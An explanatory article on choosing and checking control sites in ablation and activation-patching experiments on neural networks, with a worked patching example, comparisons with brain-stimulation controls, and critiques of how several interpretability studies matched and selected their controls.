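# Control sites in ablation and activation-patching experiments: how to choose them, check them and read a null effect

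## What is a control site, and what question does it answer?

A control site is a place inside a neural network where researchers repeat an intervention they have made elsewhere, expecting it to have little or no effect. Control sites are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by the computations inside it. In a typical experiment, researchers change the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way from input to output) at a target site and measure how much the output changes. Each calculation in a network feeds later ones, and a large enough change almost anywhere can spoil the output, so a large effect at the target site is not enough to show that the site matters for the behaviour being studied. Repeating the change at a control site tests for this problem. A large effect at the target and almost none at the control gives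 some support to site specificity, the claim that the intervention has its effect because of where it acts and would not have it at comparable sites.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the basics for non-experts. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four), and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors one layer at a time. The vectors at one token's position, one per layer, form the residual stream at that position, a sort of running state for the token.

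Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads bring in information only from earlier positions, a restriction called causal masking. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the state at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final state into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Normalizing the logits gives the probabilities of the next token.

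A site is either a component, such as an attention head or MLP, or the residual stream at a given layer and position. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the residual stream, so any component can influence any later one (Li and Subramani, 2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*), and a disturbance rarely stays local. There are also many sites to choose from, since the models in that study each have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, and more than 229,000 MLP neurons.

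### Ablation

Ablation removes a site's contribution so that researchers can compare the model with and without it. The site's activation is usually replaced in one of three ways. Zero ablation sets it to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its value from another input drawn at random. None of these carries information about the input the model is processing.

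Ablating a component can lower performance for two reasons, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that later layers needed. Spoofing is the harm from the inserted value itself, which may resemble a different input or clash with the rest of the network's state in a way that never occurred in training. To separate the two, Li and Janson searched for the constant value that does the least damage. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model should answer "John". For the median component, the loss with this constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resample ablation and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. The constant deletes just as much information as the other replacements, so Li and Janson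 attribute the excess, which is most of the loss under each standard method, to spoofing.

### Activation patching, with a worked example

Activation patching replaces an activation with a specific value from another run. (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat it and ablation within a single causal framework.) The procedure takes three runs, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out as follows:

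1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that differs in the key fact, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one site with the saved one.

Here the clean run is the donor and the corrupted run is the recipient. Researchers also patch from the corrupted run into the clean one to find which sites the model needs to keep its answer.

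To measure the effect, Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, which in this case is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". They then put it on a scale where 0 means that the patch changed nothing and 1 means that it restored the clean result in full:

normalized recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the two prompts have the same number of tokens, and we hypothesize that at layer 12 the model holds the landmark's location at the last token of the landmark's name. The numbers below are invented.

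| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | Logit difference | Normalized recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 11.5 | 14.5 | −3.0 | 0 |
| Patched at the target site | 15.1 | 12.5 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| Patched at the control site | 11.7 | 14.4 | −2.7 | 0.04 |

For the target, the recovery is (2.6 + 3.0) / (4.0 + 3.0) = 5.6 / 7.0 = 0.80. Part of this may come from disruption alone. A patch that carries no information about Paris could still scramble the model's state enough to bring the logit difference to 0. The recovery would then be 3.0 / 7.0, or 0.43, which is more than half of the target's 0.80.

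So the researcher repeats the patch at a control site. Say she picks the word "is", in the same layer and with the same donor run, and the patch moves the activation there about as far as it did at the landmark. The distance between a site's activation before and after an intervention is its displacement. The recovery is 0.04, which counts against the rival explanation that any disturbance of this size would have changed the output. If the recovery at "is" had been 0.70, she could conclude little about the landmark from the result there. But even that wouldn't prove that any disturbance of this size changes the output, because "is" comes after the landmark and the model might already have copied the location to "is".

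The word "The" at the start of the prompt would have been a useless control. Because of causal masking, its activation depends only on that token and any before it, which are identical in the two prompts. The patch would therefore replace the activation with an exact copy, and the architecture would guarantee a null effect (a measured change indistinguishable from zero) whether or not the claim about the target was true.

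Published studies use control sites in much the same way. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) studies models that take in speech but make little use of tone of voice. The main patch is at the answer position in layer 26 of one model and layer 25 of another, and the control patch is at the same position in layer 1. The control had near-zero effects, and the paper takes this to show that the main result is not a generic consequence of swapping hidden states. That conclusion seems a bit hasty, since layers 1 and 26 differ in more than location.

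Ablating the control sometimes does as much damage as ablating the target, or more. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) compared removing chosen layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B with removing the same number of random layers, over five trials. On average, removing the chosen layers hurt the model's predictions less. Without the random condition, a reader could easily have taken the damage as a sign that the chosen layers were special.

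### Four kinds of control

"Control" covers several different comparisons in this literature, and a control site is only one of them. In the Paris example they would look like this:

| Control | What the researcher does | Claim under test |
|---|---|---|
| Another site | Patches "is" instead of the landmark | The effect depends on where the patch acts |
| Another donor | Takes the activation from "Big Ben is in" | The effect depends on what the donor prompt contained |
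| Another direction | Moves the target's activation equally far, in a random direction | The effect depends on which way the activation moves, as well as how far |
| Another task | Keeps the patch and measures a different behaviour, such as grammar | The effect stops at the behaviour under study |

The Big Ben donor would remove "Rome" without supplying "Paris". If the recovery were then about 0.43, the researcher would know that roughly half of the original 0.80 came from removing the wrong answer, which she couldn't learn from any control site.

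Three of the four appear together in a workshop paper, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026). The task is to complete three-token patterns that follow a rule, such as ABA, where the third token repeats the first. With no examples in the prompt, Gemma 2-2B followed that rule 1% of the time. When Wessel patched in activations from a run with ten examples, at 16 of the model's 208 attention heads, accuracy rose to 56%. Patching random heads outside this group gave less than 1%. The random heads test the rival explanation that any patch from the ten-example run would have raised accuracy. They had almost no room to show damage because accuracy was already at 1%, but damage wouldn't explain the increase.

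Wessel's donor control kept the rule and changed all the tokens. When she patched one stage of the circuit alone, this donor retained 73% of the original gain in Gemma. In Llama 3.1-8B, it gave 36% accuracy, compared with 39% for the original donor. The interesting finding is that the effect survives this control, since it suggests that those heads carry mostly the rule, plus some information about particular tokens in Gemma. To test whether direction mattered, Wessel added a vector derived from the heads' outputs to the residual stream at layer 12. This raised accuracy to 86%, while random vectors of the same length gave 0.5%.

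Other studies use stricter direction controls. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) compared each real direction with 32 random ones, and accepted a random direction only if its length matched the real direction's to the last bit. Each comparison also included four patches that should have no effect, such as replacing an activation with itself, to check that the patching code did not change the output on its own.

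An intervention can pass one of these controls and fail another. Li and Subramani, in a preprint on five models and six tasks, ablated circuits, which are small sets of components that appear to be responsible for a task. They expected removing any set of components to reduce accuracy somewhat, so they compared each circuit with a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLPs. Ablating circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks clearly reduced accuracy more than ablating the random sets on five of the six tasks. But when they ablated the circuits of other tasks instead, accuracy on the original task fell almost as much, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points under one method of finding circuits and 5.4 under the other. This suggests that the components were important for nearly all the tasks, not specifically for one. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal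 Claims?* (2026) reports a milder version of this pattern. In its main experiment, ablating five selected heads had a clearly larger effect than ablating either random heads or heads from the same layers (p = 0.001 for each), but the evidence that it affected the target task more than a control task was only suggestive (p = 0.078).

### The precedent in brain research

Neuroscientists faced these problems first. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a coil held over the scalp induces an electric field in the brain tissue beneath it, and researchers look for changes in a person's performance on a task. The coil also clicks loudly and produces a sensation on the skin, either of which could affect performance. Sham stimulation, in which the coil is held away from the head, doesn't reproduce the skin sensation. Many studies therefore use an active control site, very often the vertex at the top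 of the head, where the person hears and feels the same things but the electric field supposedly doesn't affect performance.

Jung, Bungert and colleagues (2016), in *Vertex Stimulation as a Control Site for Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, tested that supposition by scanning people's brains during stimulation. They found no increases in activity but widespread decreases, especially in the default mode network, a set of regions active when people are at rest. They concluded that the vertex is usable as a control but not entirely inert. Hobot, Klincewicz and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research*, are less comfortable with using it, partly because a decrease in the scanner's signal may also reflect a real change in neural activity. Their more basic objection is that researchers pick the area least likely to matter, and a null effect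 there cannot show that the target alone carries out the function. Showing that would, in theory, require stimulating every other area. They suggest choosing a control area with a good chance of influencing the function, while noting that such an area might act on the target indirectly.

Researchers still use the vertex as a control site. *Context-dependent abstraction of temporal relationships during naturalistic episodic memory* gives as one reason that the folding of the brain leaves the stimulated tissue far from the coil, which weakens the pulses. The distance makes a null effect more likely, but it also gives the control site a smaller dose than the target.

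Lesion research contributed a stronger design, the double dissociation. In a single dissociation, damage to area A impairs task 1 but not task 2. This is suggestive, but task 1 may be harder or a more sensitive test, in which case damage anywhere would affect it first. A double dissociation adds an area B whose damage impairs task 2 but not task 1. The standard example, which *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* repeats, pairs Broca's area, where lesions impair speech production, with Wernicke's area, where they impair comprehension. The design combines a site control with a task control, and each area serves as the control for the other. It also shows that damage to each area has an effect, which a lone control site with a null effect cannot show.

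Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, applied this logic to six language models and 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task they found the 0.1% of MLP neurons that mattered most, replaced those neurons' activations with values from an altered version of the problem, and measured accuracy on all the other tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average for tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% for tasks in other domains. The pattern held in both directions but was weaker for some domains. Replacing the activations of physical reasoning neurons, for example, lowered accuracy by 16.0% within their domain and 4.1% outside it. Li and Subramani likewise found that circuits of single neurons were far more specific to their tasks than circuits of whole heads and MLP blocks,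 so the size of the ablated unit probably explains much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies.

Even a clean double dissociation does not establish that the two functions have separate mechanisms. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites older work that found double dissociations in connectionist networks, the forerunners of today's models, even though those networks had no separable modules in any strong sense.

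## How do researchers choose control sites?

A control site can rule out a rival explanation only if that explanation applies equally to the control and the target. Suppose the target matters only because it lies in an early layer, where damage spreads to all later layers. A random head will probably come from a later layer and show little effect, and the researcher will wrongly attribute the difference to the target's function rather than its position. So the choice of control largely determines what the comparison can show. Researchers commonly use five rules to choose controls, and many studies combine two or more.

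| How the researcher picks the control | Rival explanation it removes | Rival explanations it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all sites of the same kind | Changing this many sites anywhere has the effect | The target's depth or strength accounts for the effect |
| At random from the target's own layer | Any site at this depth has the effect | The target is more active than its neighbours, or adds more to the residual stream |
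| By matching activation norm or other statistics | Any site with these statistics has the effect | The target differs in some property that nobody matched |
| By arguing in advance that the site is irrelevant | The intervention does damage even where it has no reason to | The control differs from the target in depth, strength or activity |
| By taking the lowest scores in an earlier scan | Even the sites that seem least involved have the effect | Many ordinary sites would have as large an effect as the target |

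### Random draws from the whole model

The simplest rule is to list all the sites of the same kind as the targets and draw as many at random as there are targets. Wessel's random heads in the previous section came from a similar draw. If ablating the targets does far more damage than ablating the random sets, the number of sites ablated can't explain the difference.

Removing some sites in such a pool can do far more damage than removing others, though. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* removed random sets of six layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B. One set included layer 0, and removing it raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to 204,370. Sets without layer 0 averaged about 350. A mean over five such sets mostly reflects whether layer 0 was drawn, so the evidence that random removal did more damage than the chosen removal is weaker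 than the averages suggest.

The pool may also contain the targets. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, a single-author preprint, ablates each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small separately and takes the five with the largest effects as targets. On prompts held back for testing, ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.412 on average. For random sets of five heads, the average was 0.029. But the random sets were drawn from all 144 heads, so about one in six contained at least one target. The targets contribute 5 × 0.412 / 144 ≈ 0.014 to the random average, about half of it, and excluding them would lower it to about 0.015. The overlap is harmless here because it makes the difference between targets and controls look smaller than it is, and the difference is still large. With a larger target set or a smaller effect, the overlap could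 hide a real difference.

### Draws from the target's own layers

To deal with differences in depth, many researchers draw controls only from the layers that contain targets. For a single head, this just means picking another head from the same layer. For a set of heads, the procedure is as follows:

1. Count the target heads in each layer.
2. In each of those layers, list the heads that are not targets. Leave out every target, including those that another draw will replace.
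3. From each list, draw as many heads as the layer has targets, at random and without replacement.
4. Combine the draws into one control set, apply the same intervention to it and record the effect.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 to build up a control distribution.

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) give the example of a target set with two heads in layer 10, one in layer 15 and one in layer 19. Their main model, Pythia-410M, has 16 heads per layer, so excluding the target heads leaves 14 eligible heads in layer 10 and 15 in each of the other two layers. There are 91 ways to choose two heads from 14, which gives 91 × 15 × 15 = 20,475 possible control sets. Li and colleagues drew 120 control sets per run in their main experiment.

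The researchers also tested whether heads found with artificial prompts matter for ordinary language. The model read 16 reports, such as "the item is open", and had to say whether more of them supported one state than the other. Ablating eight heads selected using only strings of repeated symbols lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for layer-matched random sets. The number and depth of the heads therefore seem to explain little of the drop, although the preprint gives no confidence interval for this comparison.

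Replacing the targets one at a time, each with another head from its layer, works if every target lies in a different layer, but can produce faulty control sets if targets share a layer. In the GPT-2 small study, three of the five targets lie in layer 0, which has 12 heads. Suppose a researcher replaces each of the three independently with a random one of the 11 other heads in the layer. The chance that at least one replacement is itself a target is 1 − (9/11)³, or 45%. The same head may also replace two targets. Of the 11³ = 1,331 equally likely outcomes, only 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 give three different heads that are not targets, so 62% of the draws would be faulty.

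Including a target among the controls makes the control effect too large, which can hide a real difference. If the researcher ablates the whole set at once, a duplicate control leaves fewer distinct sites in the control set than in the target set, so ablating the controls does less damage and the difference between targets and controls is exaggerated. The GPT-2 small study averages the effects of separate ablations, so a duplicate there would count one head twice and make the control averages more variable. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* avoids both problems in its layer-matched control by excluding all targets and drawing without replacement.

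A layer can also have too few non-target heads to serve as controls. *Thought Anchors* (2025) reports ablating 128, 256 and 512 "receiver heads", which are heads with high kurtosis (here, a measure of how unevenly a head spreads its attention). The controls were random heads from the same layers. But in the 512-head condition, most heads in some late layers were targets, so the researchers used the heads with the lowest kurtosis as controls in those layers and accepted some overlap with the targets. If 60% of a layer's heads are targets and the control is the 60% with the lowest kurtosis, the two sets share 20% of the layer's heads. The 512-head comparison therefore mixes two rules for selecting controls and ablates some of the same heads in both conditions, so the smaller ablations are easier to interpret.

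Matching on layer raises the average control effect in GPT-2 small. Non-target heads from the targets' own layers had an average effect of 0.051, more than three times the 0.015 estimated above for non-target heads across the whole model. Depth therefore matters, but it explains only a small part of the targets' effect of 0.412.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) ablates selected heads to stop vision models from being misled by words written on an image. In a large vision-language model, this raised accuracy by about one percentage point. Ablating a layer-matched control, a random set with the same number of heads in each layer, gave almost the same accuracy on the easy and medium images, to within five answers out of 3,166. Ablating the selected heads did better only on the hard images, by 28 answers. The researchers drew just one random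 set per difficulty level, so the comparison is weak evidence, and they sensibly don't claim that their selected heads are superior in this kind of model.

The same kind of control can also support one claim and undermine another. In the preprint *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) selected 12 sets of 100 heads that attend strongly to the part of an image that a question is about. When they stopped a set from attending to the image, the model's probability of the right answer fell, and for two of the sets their measure of this drop was 17 to 19 standard deviations above the layer-matched random sets. But when they forced the heads to attend to a chosen region, none of the 12 sets steered the answer better than its layer-matched controls. These results suggest that the model depends on some of these heads more than on other heads in the same layers,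 but that steering works about as well with those other heads.

### Matching on activation statistics

Two sites in the same layer can still differ in how often they are active and how much they add to the residual stream. This is a particular problem for features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each feature has an activation, which is how strongly it is present, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds. Most features are inactive on most inputs, and ablating an inactive feature removes nothing, so a random feature is often a poor control.

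*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses control features matched on activity. In its experiments, Llama-3.3-70B sometimes corrected itself after researchers had steered it off course. Ablating 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. The researchers then ablated three random sets of 26 features that were active about as often and as strongly, which gave a rate of 4.2%. This counts against the explanation that removing any 26 equally active features would reduce self-correction. However, the control ablations raised the rate by 0.4 points. If that is just chance, a drop of 1.0 points is suggestive but not overwhelming evidence.

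Similar average activations don't guarantee similar displacements, because features that point in different directions can partly cancel or reinforce one another. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) matches the displacement itself. For each control set, the researchers add features in random order until the vector they would remove is about as long as the vector removed with the target set:

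| ‖removed with control‖ − ‖removed with target‖ | ≤ τ × ‖removed with target‖

Here τ is the tolerance. Matching the lengths lets researchers separate which features they remove from how much they remove. But the number of features is no longer fixed, so a control set might reach the same length with many weak features while the target has a few strong ones.

Close matching has another cost: some targets have no good match. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) illustrates this with a comparison between features in one quartile of a "dominance" score and features in the other three. The two groups differed in how often they fired, by 0.715 standard deviations. To remove this difference, the researchers ranked features by firing frequency and paired each one with the nearest unused control. They dropped a feature if no control lay within a set distance, known as a caliper:

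| Caliper, in percentile points | Share of pairs kept | Remaining difference in frequency, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.2% | 0.034 |
| 10 | 69.6% | 0.080 |
| 20 | 86.2% | 0.165 |

The strictest caliper almost eliminated the difference but also dropped nearly half the features, so the result applies only to those that remain. Reporting both columns, as this study does, is therefore useful. The accuracy gap was 1.59 percentage points before matching and 2.00 to 2.45 afterwards, so firing frequency alone did not produce it. The two groups of features could still differ in content, for example if one tracked syntax and the other meaning.

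Content matters because a control may match the target in strength and still be unable to affect the measured output. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) pairs each feature tied to a single token with five random features of similar magnitude, ablated at the same positions. Ablating the controls left at least 99.96% of the output measure intact. But that measure concerned the target feature's own token, and a feature about something else is unlikely to affect it. Matching on magnitude does rule out the explanation that any equally strong feature would have done the damage. A second check supports this, since single-token features did more damage than controls even in the lowest quarter by activation magnitude.

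The property used to match controls can also affect how important a site appears. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), ablating one head of Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times as much damage as ablating heads with a similar activation norm. The ratio fell to 1.2 when the researchers instead used heads with a similar output projection norm. The output projection is the matrix that converts a head's result into what it adds to the residual stream.

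Researchers should never match controls on the effect of the intervention itself, since that would erase the difference under test. *ObserverBench* (2026) explicitly leaves causal outcomes out of its matching. It pairs each of its eight selected heads with a control from the same layer and the same group of heads that share keys and values, matched on output norm and on how specifically the head attends. On 256 new prompts, ablating the selected heads still reduced the model's preference for the right answer much more than ablating the controls.

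### PhysSAE's ten nearest features

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, use a matching rule that looks stricter than it is. They studied small neural networks that learn to solve physics equations, and trained sparse autoencoders with 512 features on the last hidden layer. For each physical quantity, such as the amplitude of a wave, the target is the feature whose activation correlates best with that quantity across space and time. They describe the controls as features with similar activation statistics that are not aligned with the quantity. For a target t and a candidate k, they compute

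control score(k) = | z̄ₖ − z̄ₜ | + | ‖dₖ‖ − ‖dₜ‖ |

where z̄ is a feature's mean activation and ‖d‖ is the length of its decoder vector. The ten candidates with the lowest scores become the controls.

But their training procedure fixes every decoder vector at length 1, so the second term is always zero and the rule matches only mean activation. The formula also has no term for alignment and excludes only the target. This could matter a good deal because feature activations in these autoencoders can't be negative. As Patil and colleagues explain, a quantity that takes both signs therefore needs two features, one for its positive part and one for its negative part. If the two parts are about equally large, the target's partner may have nearly the same mean activation and end up among the controls.

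To compare targets with controls, the researchers ablated each feature and measured how much of the domain (the range of positions and times) contained 80% of the resulting change. A smaller share means a more localized effect. They subtracted the average share for the controls from the share for the target, so a negative difference favours the target:

| Equation | Target minus controls |
|---|---|
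| Heat | −0.025 |
| Schrödinger | −0.013 |
| Burgers | +0.005 |
| Allen–Cahn | +0.043 |
| Convection, easy | +0.049 |
| Convection, hard | +0.125 |

By this definition, the targets were less localized than the controls for four of the six equations, but the text presents the positive values as an advantage for the targets. Either the stated sign or the claim that the targets are more localized must be wrong, so the comparison as reported doesn't support that claim.

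Another problem would remain whichever controls were chosen. The last hidden layer feeds into the output linearly, so the change in the output at each point is the feature's activation there times a constant. The map of the effect therefore has exactly the same shape as the map of the activation, and one could calculate how localized the effect is, for both targets and controls, without ablating anything.

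### Sites that should be irrelevant

A researcher can also choose a control site by arguing in advance that it has nothing to do with the behaviour, rather than by matching it to the target site. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, ablated features that respond to spatial information in language models. Accuracy fell by 29% on questions about orientation and by 14.5% on questions that require following a series of movements. Ablating non-spatial features had a negligible effect. No model answered more than 28% of the orientation questions correctly, which is close to chance, so the 29% must be a relative drop, equal to about eight percentage points at most.

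One advantage of this rule is that it doesn't depend on noisy measurements of the effect. It also commits the researcher to a prediction that could fail, and a large effect at a supposedly irrelevant site would be a clear warning. A null effect is harder to interpret, because whatever makes a site irrelevant often makes it different in other ways too. For example, non-spatial features may be less active on spatial questions, so ablating them would remove less. The layer 1 control in *Represented but Ignored* and the vertex in brain stimulation have much the same weakness. Some researchers pick a position because its activations look unlike the target's, and the next section covers that rule.

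Combining an argument about relevance with matching is usually better than relying on either alone. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) does this for heads that retrieve a "needle", a relevant passage in a long text. The control heads contribute as much to the correct answer's logit as the selected heads do, but they mostly use information from outside the needle. Ablating the control heads left performance near its baseline, much like ablating random heads, while ablating the selected heads caused a steep decline. Because the contributions were the same size, this is decent evidence that their source matters.

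### The lowest scorers in an earlier scan

Researchers often find their targets by scoring every site, which makes it convenient to pick controls from the bottom of the same ranking. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama3-70B in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using the same kind of ABA and ABB patterns that Wessel later used. They first used activation patching to give each head a causal mediation score, averaged over 20 prompts. The score is how much patching the head shifts the logit difference towards the answer that the hypothesis predicts.

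The test used ablation on 20 different prompts. The researchers ablated the head with the highest causal mediation score, then the top two, and so on through all the heads in the model. In the control condition, they instead ablated the lowest-scoring head in the same layer as each of these heads. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero when they ablated the high-scoring heads. In the control condition, it fell to zero only after they had ablated almost all the heads.

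The two conditions could have given similar results, because a head can have a strong effect when patched and still be dispensable when ablated, for instance if other heads carry the same information. Using new prompts also reduces the influence of some of the noise in the original scores. But Yang and colleagues compared the highest-scoring heads with the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, which is the most favourable comparison. It shows that the high scorers matter more than the heads that seemed to matter least, but not whether they matter more than a typical head in their layer. A random draw from the remaining heads would have tested that.

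The control condition is also hard to interpret once the sets become large, so the early part of the curves is the informative part. If a layer contains several targets, the rule, taken literally, would select the same lowest-scoring head each time. Presumably the researchers moved on to the next-lowest head, since they eventually ablated almost all of them. But once more than half of a layer's heads are targets, some controls must also be targets, and at the end of the series both conditions ablate the entire model.

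When scores have a sign, "lowest" can also mean either most negative or closest to zero. The most negative score suggests a head that works against the behaviour, while the head with a score closest to zero has the least influence. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) uses one control set of heads with the smallest absolute scores and another of heads with the most negative scores. Performance with the near-zero heads was indistinguishable from the baselines, while performance with the negative heads was often below them. A study that uses only the most negative heads as controls may therefore exaggerate the gap between the selected heads and the controls, because the control heads can themselves lower performance.

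### Choosing both sites from the same noisy scan

The lowest-scorer rule becomes seriously misleading if researchers use the same scan to pick the target and the control and to report their effects. Suppose a model has 144 heads, as GPT-2 small does, and none has any true effect, so each measured effect is pure noise. Assume the noise is independent across heads and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

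The chance that a single head scores below zσ is Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance that all 144 do is Φ(z)¹⁴⁴. To find the typical highest score, we set this to one half:

Φ(z) = 0.5^(1/144) ≈ 0.9952, so z ≈ 2.6

By symmetry, the typical lowest score is about 2.6 standard deviations below the mean. The researcher would therefore find a gap of about 5.2σ between "target" and "control" even though no head in the model does anything. An ordinary significance test assumes that the two heads were picked in advance, in which case their difference would have a standard deviation of only 1.4σ. The test would put the gap at about 3.7 standard deviations, with a p-value of roughly 0.0002.

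Using sets of heads doesn't help much. The top five of the 144 would average about 2.2σ above the mean and the bottom five about 2.2σ below it. Averaging also reduces the expected noise, so the result would look even more significant. Drawing the control at random from the remaining heads removes about half the gap between target and control, because the control's expected score is then close to zero. The other half comes from picking the target for its high score, and only new data can remove it.

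Real scans contain both noise and true differences between sites, and the bias depends on how large the noise is relative to those differences. In the GPT-2 small study, the rankings of the 144 heads on two separate halves of the prompts had a correlation of 0.974, so the rankings probably contained little noise. With few prompts or small effects, noise could easily dominate. Measuring the final effects on prompts that weren't used for selection removes this bias, but the lowest scorer still isn't a typical site. If the true effects in a layer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a head of average importance will score about 0.5 higher than the lowest one, however much data the researchers collect.

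## Is a position with low representational similarity a good control?

Low similarity can be a good or a bad reason for choosing a control site, depending on what the researcher compares. Take the position "is" in the Paris example. Its activation might look unlike the activation at the landmark. Or the donor and recipient runs might have very different activations at "is", in which case a patch there changes a lot. Or the activations at "is", taken over many prompts, might fail to form a pattern that a theory predicts, such as a map with neighbouring landmarks close together. People could describe any of these as low representational similarity, but the consequences differ:

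| What the researcher compares | What low similarity means for the control |
|---|---|
| Activations at the target and at the control | The control is less likely to carry the target's information, but also less likely to match the target in other ways |
| Donor and recipient activations at the control | The patch makes a large change, so a null effect is more informative |
| The geometry of the control's activations and a reference structure | Very little, because the model may still use a site that fits the structure poorly |

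It is hard to find published studies that chose a control site for low similarity, in any of these senses. Patil and colleagues described their control features as unaligned with the physical quantity under study, but their formula didn't measure alignment. Yang and colleagues used some heads with low causal-effect scores as controls, and *Thought Anchors* used some with low scores for uneven attention, but neither score measures similarity. The rule therefore has to be judged mostly by reasoning, with some evidence from studies of related questions.

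Researchers usually measure similarity in one of three ways. The cosine of two activation vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) takes the distances between activations for all pairs of inputs at one site and rank-correlates them with the distances at another site, or with the distances that a theory predicts. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) makes a similar comparison with dot products instead of distances.

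### A control that looks unlike the target

In the Paris example, "is" was a risky control because the model might already have copied the landmark's location to that position. A position whose activation is unlike the landmark's is less likely to hold such a copy.

Some evidence links similarity to influence. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) sorted pairs of sparse autoencoder features from neighbouring layers into ten bins by similarity. For each of 11 pairs of layers, the researchers sampled ten feature pairs per bin, ablated the earlier feature and recorded how much the later one changed. The average change rose with similarity for every similarity measure they tried, and they call these measures at least weak indicators of causal effect. This supports the rule only indirectly, since they recorded the effect on the later feature rather than on the model's output.

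But dissimilar activations can still carry the same information. The model could store the location along one direction at the landmark and along an orthogonal direction at "is". The cosine would then be 0, even though Paris could be read equally well from both states. A more direct test is to train a simple classifier to read the location from the activations at "is".

The bigger problem is that activations can differ for many reasons at once. The position least similar to the landmark might be a comma in another layer, with a different norm and function. Choosing the least similar candidate selects for all these differences together, and any of them could explain a null effect. Mismatches between control and target can also produce most of an apparent effect. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), an apparent effect of 41.9 percentage points shrank to a few points once the control had as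 many sites as the target, at more comparable depths.

It can also be unclear which properties to match. For one layer of Gemma 4 31B, *Borrowed Geometry* used four properties of each of the 32 heads, including activation norm, to predict the damage from ablating that head. Together they explained 15% of the variation. Four columns of random numbers would explain about 13% on average (4/31), so this regression gives little guidance on what to match.

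Dissimilarity therefore works better for excluding candidates than for ranking them. The researcher first matches candidates to the target, then discards any that are too similar to it. Patil and colleagues could fix their rule by keeping the part of the score that matches mean activation and admitting only features whose correlation with the physical quantity is below, say, 0.1 in absolute value. The absolute value matters because a limit on the signed correlation would admit the feature for the negative part of a wave's amplitude.

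### Why a cosine of 0.9 may mean nothing

Any threshold on cosine similarity needs a baseline. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) summarizes earlier findings that a model's activations can lie in a narrow cone, where even unrelated tokens have high cosine similarity. A few dominant dimensions may cause this.

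A simple model shows how misleading this can be. Suppose every activation in a layer has length 100 and consists of two parts at right angles: a shared part of length 95, identical for all tokens, and an individual part. The individual part has length √(100² − 95²) ≈ 31. If the individual parts of two tokens are at right angles to each other, the cosine of the full activations is

95² / 100² ≈ 0.90

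So a control with a cosine of 0.90 to the target would share with it only what all tokens share. A rule that accepted only controls with a cosine below 0.5 would reject every position in the layer, because even tokens whose individual parts were exactly opposite would have a cosine of about 0.8.

Subtracting the average activation (centring) removes the shared part and lowers the cosine from 0.90 to 0. *Context Is King* (2026) centres its data before applying RSA to at most 12 averaged activations, then compares the scores with those from random permutations.

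The average has to come from many inputs. Subtracting the average of just two activations leaves exact opposites, whose cosine is −1 whatever they had in common. If n activations have equal lengths after centring, the average cosine between pairs is −1/(n − 1), or about −0.09 for 12. The researcher also has to choose which average to subtract. Subtracting the layer's overall average preserves the differences between positions, while subtracting each position's own average leaves only the variation between prompts, which matters for testing whether "is" carries the landmark's location.

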